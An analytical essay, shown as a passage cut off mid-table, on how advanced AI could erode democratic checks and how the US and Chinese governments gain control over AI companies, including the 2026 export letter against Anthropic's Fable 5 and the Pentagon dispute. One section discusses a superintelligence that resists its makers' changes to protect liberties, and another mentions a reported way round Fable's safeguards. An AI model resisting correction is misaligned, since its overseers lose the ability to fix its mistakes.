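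The landslides are probably the least plausible part of this scenario. Forethought admits that nobody knows how much better than people AI will be at politics, and the opposition would have AI too, though perhaps not as good. But leaders have dismantled checks on their power with ordinary majorities. The president in this scenario relies mainly on selective prosecution and obedient staff, and neither requires AI that is superhuman at campaigning. He gets further than his predecessors because nobody is left in the ministries to leak his plans or obstruct them. Automating the bodies whose job is to restrain him, such as the commission that counts the votes, would be especially dangerous.

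### Citizens who pay for the state

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. States have needed educated workers to compete economically and willing soldiers to fight wars, which has pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. They argue that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, so a government that wanted revenue had good reason to keep its people healthy and skilled.

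If AI did most of the work, most of the income would go to whoever owned the AI, and the state would raise its money by taxing AI profits. It would then lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect this to look sinister at first, because crime might fall, public services might improve and elections might continue. But voters would have less and less to bargain with.

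Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone would solve the problem of poverty but worsen the political one. Citizens would rely on the state for income after it had stopped relying on them for taxes, so it would gain leverage over people who no longer had any over it.

Revolution has been the last resort of people with no other leverage. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the main reply to this pessimism, summarises a model by Acemoglu and Robinson of how the threat of revolution produces democracy. In the model, the rich would rather share their wealth than face a revolt. But the threat comes and goes, and the poor expect the rich to stop sharing once it has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise to keep sharing believable, because the vote is hard to take back.

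A made-up example shows how AI might change this bargain. Suppose that a successful revolt would give the poor 60 of a country's 100 units of income, after subtracting the damage from the fighting, and a failed one would give them nothing. With a 50% chance of success, revolt is worth 30 units to them on average, so the rich have to offer at least 30 to prevent it. If AI surveillance cuts the chance to 5%, revolt is worth 3 units, and the rich only have to offer 3.

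Goldstein and Salib doubt that this will happen. Technology may also give ordinary people cheap, highly destructive weapons, so that rulers have more reason to fear them. AI agents might have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very reassuring for liberals. The first protects people by giving many otherwise weak actors the power to do great harm, which is the danger that restricting AI is meant to prevent. The second makes people's security depend on the goals AI systems happen to have.

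### The comparison with oil states

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, so Kulveit and colleagues point to the rentier state as the nearest existing case. Such a state relies on income from abroad, usually from oil, and hardly needs to tax its people. According to rentier state theory, it can buy the loyalty of its elites and its army and ignore everyone else.

Goldstein and Salib object that rentier state theory, as the economist Hazem Beblawi set it out, doesn't fit AI. The theory requires income from outside the country and an industry that needs only a few citizens to run it. In the Gulf states, the government also owns the oil. Taxes on AI would come from domestic companies, whose owners could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike. Goldstein and Salib also cite Norway, where the state largely controls the oil industry and the government still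 responds to voters.

Scholars disagree about whether oil has this effect even in oil states. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for resource wealth to keep them autocratic. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

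In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data. They pointed out that studying only countries with resources is like judging a drug by looking only at patients who took it. Most oil states did become a little more democratic, but states without oil moved much further. From 1940 to 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democracies at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, countries below that threshold became democracies at more than twice the rate of those above it, or five times the rate if the threshold is $500.

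Their explanation is that governments didn't get most of the profits from oil until the 1970s. For decades before then, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, mostly between 1973 and 1976. Oil seems to have helped autocrats only after their governments began receiving most of the income.

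Later work leaves the question open. Ross (2015) surveyed hundreds of studies and concluded that robust evidence shows oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa explain the apparent worldwide pattern. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found an apparent political curse when they did not account for countries' existing democratic institutions. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that politics in Guyana, which recently became a large oil producer, has not changed as the theory predicts.

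The evidence that oil helps existing autocrats is fairly good, though disputed, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is weak. This offers some reassurance to countries that are already democratic when AI arrives, but the comparison is limited because even an oil-rich democracy like Norway depends on its people. They staff the army and the ministries, and most of them work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages. A state with advanced AI might need none of this, which has never been true of an oil state.

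If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the income from AI also matters a great deal. Goldstein and Salib argue that if one company owned all the AI, voters could easily make the government expropriate it and share out the proceeds. That would work as long as elections kept working. But it would also give the state direct control of the money, and that change seems to have made oil dangerous.

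### Does superintelligence end liberal democracy by default?

In *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, the writer Michael Dickens argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no one person can do too much damage. He thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end that balance whoever built it, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. In his example, a Pentagon research agency builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to take the data centres, the superintelligence defeats the army. If Congress orders the agency to hand the system over, the agency refuses. Democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the system chose to preserve it.

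The argument needs three premises: the leader is so far ahead that force can't stop him, the AI obeys him even when he orders it to overthrow the government, and nobody else has a system good enough to respond.

Gradual progress in AI would undermine the assumption that someone will gain a decisive lead. Dickens accepts this, and says democracy might survive if control of AI is widely spread at every stage and each new generation is too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. He doubts that either condition will hold, since AI companies are trying to build systems that improve themselves quickly. He also thinks spreading AI so widely would probably cause more harm than it prevented.

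The premise that no rival can respond would be false if several parties kept pace in AI. Two countries with equally good AI could stop each other from ruling the world, but each government could still dominate its own citizens. To prevent that, citizens need a rival inside the country, such as a separate company or branch of government with comparable systems. The comparison of company and state control will cover how the number of AI developers affects the risk.

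In both cases, the assumption that the AI obeys would still hold. It fails only if the AI refuses, and Dickens considers a superintelligence that protects people's liberties against everyone, including its makers. Such an AI would have to resist attempts to alter it, so its makers could not correct a mistake in its design. Pettit would presumably not call its subjects free either, because their liberties would depend on its goodwill.

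Readers of the essay also objected that the government would notice what the agency was building and step in before it was finished. That is plausible, but stepping in would only change which official ends up with the superintelligence. Another objection was that the United States built the atomic bomb and remained a democracy, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, didn't take over. The bomb is a poor comparison because it can't arrest a journalist or run a ministry, so its owners still needed everyone they had needed before.

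"By strong default" seems too strong to me as a summary of what the argument supports, though the reader may—

if all three premises look likely—disagree. Dickens shows that democracy would be in great danger if they all held, but he doesn't show that they will. Slow progress would also leave the argument of Kulveit and colleagues intact, since a state can stop needing its citizens over 30 years as well as over three.

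### Slow armies, human operators and old institutions

People have expected robot armies for a long time. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". Armies buy equipment slowly and have good reasons to distrust weapons that act on their own.

The American record from 2026 partly supports this objection. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. One of its aims is to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with the technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Two months later officials were still setting deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

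Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, has moved much faster. Its ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). In the units that use them most, about 19 in 20 tasks are logistics or evacuation rather than fighting, according to *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026). *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones stopped the robots. Even the optimistic plans in *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (ForUA, 2026) have robots taking over at most a third of the infantry's work at the front.

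Robots that deliver batteries would be of little use in a coup, and people still steer most of these machines remotely. Those operators can refuse orders, just as soldiers can. But this check weakens long before the robots are fully autonomous, because one operator can replace many soldiers. If one person could direct 50 armed robots, a plot that needed 1,000 soldiers would need only 20 operators, and on the same assumptions it would stay secret about 82% of the time. A coup also needs only a few units, so the average level of automation across an army is a poor measure of the danger.

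Officials may be easier to replace than soldiers, because their work needs no robots. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that US Army Cyber Command has mapped out a network defense team made up of AI agents. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) describes a trial, now starting, in which AI helps to manage classified information. Both projects are early and have sensible purposes. But decisions about what stays secret affect what journalists and legislators can find out, and the officials who handle secrets are the ones who can expose a crime.

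Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to a single dominant power, because elections, rights and separate branches of government exist to prevent one. They also expect voters to respond to AI as earlier voters responded to industrial capitalism. Karl Marx saw real dangers in that system and predicted a crisis, but he didn't foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states and that wages would rise.

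The history is encouraging, but nineteenth-century workers could strike, and their employers and governments needed them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that nobody has seen our institutions operate without needing people, so it is hard to tell how much of their good behaviour depends on that need. A court order against a president works because officials, and if necessary soldiers, will carry it out. Courts and legislatures therefore have the most power over how a government automates its work while people still do most of it.

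## How governments gain control of AI that companies own

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a government that wants to use it for surveillance or to replace its own staff usually has to deal with a company first. The government might want information, such as customers' messages or the results of a model's safety tests. It might want to use a model, or to have a veto over who else uses it. Or it might want the model itself, which means a copy of the weights (the trained parameters) and the chips and staff to run and improve it.

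In the United States, the government can get information and vetoes fairly easily but would find it hard to take a model. The means of control below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Means | Who can use it | What it mainly obtains | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal pressure | Any official | Early access, delays | Officials may not coerce companies to suppress speech |
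| Purchasing terms | Agencies that buy AI | Use of a model | Agencies may not punish contractors for speech |
| Security clearances | The executive branch | A say over staff, and secrecy | Very little, since courts rarely review decisions |
| Compelled disclosure | Police, intelligence agencies | Information | Warrants, or a secret court's approval |
| Licences and export rules | The Commerce Department | A veto over release | The powers Congress has granted |
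| Part ownership | Whoever holds the shares | Income, votes or a veto | The company must consent or receive payment |
| Defense Production Act | The president and his delegates | First call on a company's products | The order must serve national defence |
| Nationalisation | Congress, with the president | The model itself | The president can't act alone, and owners must receive fair payment |

### Soft nationalisation

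In 2024 Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, predicted that the US government would gain control of frontier AI through a mixture of these means, without taking over the companies. The group called this soft nationalisation. It expected the government to add measures as its security worries grew, and to stop once it had enough influence. The group listed 13 kinds of measure, each with mild and drastic versions. Oversight, for example, could range from receiving data on how customers use a model to stationing officials permanently inside the company.

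The group thought full nationalisation unlikely because it would be expensive and disruptive. Investors had already put more than $1 trillion into frontier AI, and some developers are part of companies such as Google, whose other products depend on the developers' work. Officials also tend to believe that private competition keeps the United States ahead of China. If they can get what they want through a contract and a few rules, they have little reason to face the lawsuits that nationalisation would bring.

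In one of the group's scenarios, American spies learn in 2029 that China is developing drone swarms that can fight without human control. The US government makes AI companies devote staff and chips to military work, requires their key researchers to hold security clearances, and puts its representatives on their boards. The companies stay private but lose much of their freedom to decide what to build.

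A reader objected that much of the list is ordinary regulation, and that calling it nationalisation might put off people who would accept some monitoring. Convergence Analysis agreed that the term fits the milder measures badly. Health inspections, for example, don't make a restaurant partly nationalised. The term fits better once officials decide who gets a model, when, and for what purpose.

By that standard, soft nationalisation had begun in the United States by mid-2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* It predicts that the government will seek visibility first, then a say over releases, and then classified projects and priority access to chips. The government would seize labs outright only if those steps failed or a crisis intervened.

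### Requests and pressure

The easiest way for a government to influence a company is to ask for its cooperation. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving officials early access. The Cairo Review describes executives who now believe that officials expect early access and regular consultation before any big launch, whatever the law requires.

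Later that month the government asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI could have refused, but it probably felt some pressure to comply because the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to switch off two models two weeks earlier.

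The Supreme Court has set limits on this kind of pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. The commission could not ban books, and the distributors were in theory free to ignore it, but the Court held that this was still censorship because people don't lightly disregard an official's thinly veiled threats.

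The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its unrelated breaches if it stopped doing business with gun groups, including the National Rifle Association. All nine justices agreed that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use regulatory power to coerce them.

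Neither case would help much if the government asked an AI company to delay a model. The First Amendment stops officials from suppressing speech, and a request to hold back a model that is good at hacking isn't obviously about speech. Somebody also has to sue. A company that has decided to cooperate won't, and its customers would struggle to. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people said that officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts. The Court ruled that they couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals. Even after the NRA's victory, an appeals court dismissed its claim against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

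Informal pressure fails when a company refuses and the official has nothing to threaten it with. It can also produce promises that companies don't have to keep. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026, and in December they accepted deadlines, including one for hiring outside auditors by the end of the year. But the accord is non-binding and doesn't make clear what happens to a company that breaks it, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

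Informal arrangements are also hard for outsiders to inspect. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called on the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress could see it while writing its own rules.

### Contracts and clearances

An agency can get a company's AI on the terms it wants by refusing to sign a contract unless the company changes its usage policy, which forbids customers certain uses. Agencies have wide freedom to choose their suppliers, but they can't use it to punish criticism. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a Kansas rubbish haulier who said he had lost his county contract for criticising the commissioners. EFF, a digital rights group, makes a similar argument about the Pentagon's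 blacklisting of Anthropic.

Restricting frontier AI to a handful of companies helps a government that wants to keep a capability off the market more than one that wants to use it. Blocking a capability means stopping every developer, which is easier when there are few. A government that wants to use a frontier model needs only one developer to agree, so it benefits from having more competitors to try if a company refuses or withdraws.

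Security clearances give officials a say in who works on classified projects and legal power to restrict what those people tell the public. Courts provide almost no check on clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the executive branch decides who gets a clearance and that outsiders shouldn't normally second-guess it. An engineer who loses a clearance after objecting to a project would struggle to prove that the objection was the reason. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic already has engineers working inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and runs cyber operations.

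Security clearances are a poor way to control a whole company, because they are generally open only to citizens and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. If every important researcher had to have one, the company would lose a large part of its staff.

### Compelled disclosure

People tell chatbots things they might not put in an email, so an AI company's records are useful to police and intelligence agencies. Police investigating a crime can get a warrant for them. Intelligence agencies seeking foreigners' messages can use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress wrote the law for communications companies and in 2024 widened it to cover many businesses with access to the equipment that carries or stores messages. The law probably covers companies that run chatbots, though the programme's secrecy makes that hard to confirm.

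A company can challenge an order in the special court that oversees the programme. Yahoo did so in 2007, under an earlier version of the law. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost. The public didn't learn most of the details until 2014.

These powers give the government information but no control over the model. They also fail if the company, like Signal, keeps very little data. But when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That is a sensible safety measure, but it also means that a government can demand a month of conversations.

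The government can demand information about models too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety test results and any large computing clusters they had. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Export rules as a veto

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people don't give their nationality when they sign up for a cloud service, and that the order didn't stop Americans from passing on a model's answers.

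*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what prompted the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

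The Commerce Department issued the letter through an unusually quick procedure. It normally has to publish a new rule and invite comments, but an "is informed" letter lets it tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, starting at once. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China, but had never issued one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

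It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that members thought Commerce lacked this power. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from any country.

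Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might argue that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, since someone who asks the model enough questions can train another model on the answers (distillation). But the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, the version that computers run, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But the letter restricted two whole models and didn't mention particular answers.

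Anthropic could have made all these arguments, but it complied the same day. Deliberate violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, so it is risky for executives to disobey an order and hope that a court will later agree with them. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. A week later Commerce lifted the restrictions. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the conditions as reading like a requirement for getting back online.

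The government used a letter of uncertain legality to keep a major product off the market for 18 days, and won concessions from its maker. A veto gives officials something to trade for permission to use a model, or for anything else they want, though it doesn't itself let them use the model. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law.

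Vetoes can also drive customers away. The Cairo Review predicts that foreign governments and businesses will become more interested in Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't switch off. If enough customers leave, fewer people will use the products that the United States can veto.

### Shares in AI companies

On 5 June 2026, a week before the export letter, President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public. Under one version of the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay households a dividend. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) collects reports that White House officials had been discussing this with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reported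 that the remarks surprised some other companies.

Trump said on 10 June that he would soon meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss the idea, and he was still exploring it on 22 June (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and had proposed that other American developers do the same. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried the report and noted that the other developers might not agree.

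Senator Bernie Sanders had gone much further in early June, proposing that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders weren't far apart on some of the economics. But at the $852 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in March, a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion and a 50% stake would be worth $426 billion.

Neither proposal appears to have produced a deal or a law by early December. In June, Stan (2026) observed in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for the president's idea. Sanders's version would need an act of Congress, and companies would probably argue in court that the government had to pay for the shares. The White House reached agreements with AI companies in September and December, but as The News International describes them, they cover safety, auditing and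 cybersecurity and include no transfer of shares.

How much control a government would gain from a stake depends more on the type of share than on the percentage. Some shares give the holder part of the profits but no vote, others carry votes, and a "golden share" carries a veto over particular decisions. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake worth billions of dollars, but got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It had gained much more control over US Steel two months earlier, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company and the government received a single golden share. That share pays nothing, but it lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters.

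A 5% stake in OpenAI without votes would therefore give the government little formal power. It wouldn't make the public rich either, since $42.6 billion is roughly $330 for each of about 130 million households, and only if the fund sold the whole stake at that price. A golden share with a veto over model releases or changes to the usage policy would worry liberals much more, however small the share, because it would permanently give officials the power that the export letter gave them for 18 days.

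Even shares without votes could affect how officials behave. If the government owned part of OpenAI alone, it would regulate OpenAI and its rivals while making money when OpenAI beat them. If every developer gave up the same percentage of its shares, the government would have less reason to favour one of them but more reason to protect the industry. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) interprets the arrangement more cynically, as companies paying Trump a cut so that he won't attack them. On that view, the stake is both a result of government control and a means of gaining it.

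### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and has to renew most of it from time to time. Under its main power, the president can make a company accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Agencies use this power routinely, mostly to get parts for weapons on time. The government could presumably also use it to make an AI company give the army access to a model, or a data centre put the army's work first.

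It is less clear whether the Act could make a company supply something it doesn't sell, such as a model without its usual restrictions. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. A company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms and that a retrained model is a new product. The government could reply that the Act also lets the president allocate services and facilities as he thinks necessary for defence. Courts have rarely had to decide the limits of this very broad language, and the Pentagon's threat to use the Act against Anthropic has made the question more pressing.

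The Defense Production Act gives the government use of a company's products without ownership. The original version also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Act also cannot make employees work well. The government can order a company to provide a military version of a model, but the engineers who would have to build it can resign.

### Seizure and nationalisation

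In April 1952, during the Korean War and with a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running them for the government. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do this. No law authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents such a power but decided against it.

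Lawyers now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI company would therefore look for a law that could plausibly authorise the seizure, and would be in a much stronger position if a court accepted that it did.

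The *Youngstown* ruling restrains presidents but leaves Congress free to nationalise an industry. The Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay the owners fairly. Buying OpenAI alone at its March valuation would cost about as much as the Pentagon's 2025 budget. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, though The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning.

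The steel case also protects AI companies less than it protected steel companies. When Truman lost, he returned the mills, and their owners had what they started with. If officials seized a model's weights, they could copy them within hours, long before any court ruled. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but it would be hard to check that they had.

A model's weights would be of limited use to a government without people who know how to run and improve them, and a hostile takeover might drive those people out. A government with a stolen or seized model could soon be a generation behind. This dependence on skilled staff gives companies some protection, but the protection weakens as AI does more of the work of building AI, just as a ruler needs soldiers less once robots can replace them.

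### Does existing law already suffice?

Seth Herd's *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) argues that current law is enough for governments to take control of AGI once officials take it seriously as a military technology. Export controls, secrecy rules and the Defense Production Act are broad, and Herd expects officials to stretch them, or quickly get new powers, in anything that looks like an emergency. By contrast, some people who study AI expect governments to be too slow or too constrained to take control.

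He also thinks the government may not need to use the laws openly. In his scenario, a couple of men visit each leading developer and say that their bosses would like to follow the company's progress unofficially, and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress out of it. They might mention the legal consequences of not cooperating. The company lets them in, and they watch until someone decides that the government should take over.

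Herd says he is not an expert in law or government, and his list of relevant laws came from chatbots. The events of 2026 are better evidence for his view than the list. He predicted that a company would be foolish to answer the government with "see you in court". Anthropic complied within hours with an order that several lawyers thought was legally weak, and OpenAI complied with a request without being ordered to.

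But "take control" is too broad. The government has shown that it can stop a company from offering a model. It hasn't shown that existing law lets it force a company to build something or hand over its weights. Doing either would need a generous reading of the Defense Production Act or a new law, and a company that might lose everything would have much more reason to fight than Anthropic had over a suspension that both sides wanted to end. Herd's argument is strongest for monitoring and vetoes. His argument for possession relies on his expectation that governments do what they want in a crisis, but in *Youngstown* the government tried to seize private property during a war and lost.

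### China's formal routes

The Chinese government has formal means of influencing private companies, so it doesn't have to stretch old laws in the same way. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Some scholars of Chinese law read this as a general duty and doubt that it lets an agency demand whatever it likes. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, but a company that thinks a demand is unlawful can't challenge it before an independent court.

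The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party branch in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires companies to accommodate the branch's activities. In some private companies the branches mainly organise study sessions, while in others senior managers sit on the party committee, so the party can learn of decisions and object to them before they become public.

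Special state shares give a government more control than ordinary shares do. In 2021 a company with state backing bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok and is also a large AI developer. The purchase came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it gave the state more influence than the US government got from its 10% of Intel.

These powers leave Beijing little need to nationalise AI companies. The Cairo Review calls its approach state steering. Besides exerting influence inside companies, the state can decide who gets subsidised computing power, what government bodies buy, and which models may be offered to the public. It could compel AI companies to do far more than it does now, but they depend on talented engineers who could work elsewhere, and a developer that spends its time reporting to officials may fall behind. Although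 China is therefore further from formally nationalising its AI companies than many Americans assume, it is closer to running them in practice than the United States is to running its own.

The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved with the military, whereas the Pentagon and the NSA already use American models. American officials dispute the finding about China. One told Reuters in 2025 that the developer DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Whichever account is right, a government's legal power over companies is a poor guide to how much it uses their AI.

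The United States and China still differ in how they treat a company that objects. Anthropic publicly criticised the export order on the day it arrived, and a customer sued the government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by his payments company, Ant Group. American companies can't be sure of avoiding retaliation either. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

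## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed the government's export letter within hours. In February it had refused a demand from the Pentagon, and the administration responded by trying to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor. Two courts have since ruled on that response and reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws.

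### The contract and the two exceptions

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

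National security customers used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, under a looser usage policy than the public one. The policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that choose and kill their targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exceptions, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run weapons alone, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not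 written for what AI makes possible (the government's purchases from data brokers are one example). Better models would weaken the argument about reliability but strengthen the one about surveillance.

The demand soon applied to the whole industry. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

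Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with the company. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that the military can't do without it.

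Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that time. About an hour later Hegseth directed the Pentagon to apply the supply chain label. He also announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

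That boycott threatened Anthropic far more than losing the contract did. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed.

On 3 March Hegseth formally made the designation under two laws. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a label publicly, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The main justification was a four-page memo that described Anthropic as a hostile party, written by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

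### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One of the laws, from 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic took its other claims, including those against the president's order and the boycott, to Judge Lin's court in San Francisco.

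| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "subvert" a national security system | "Manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
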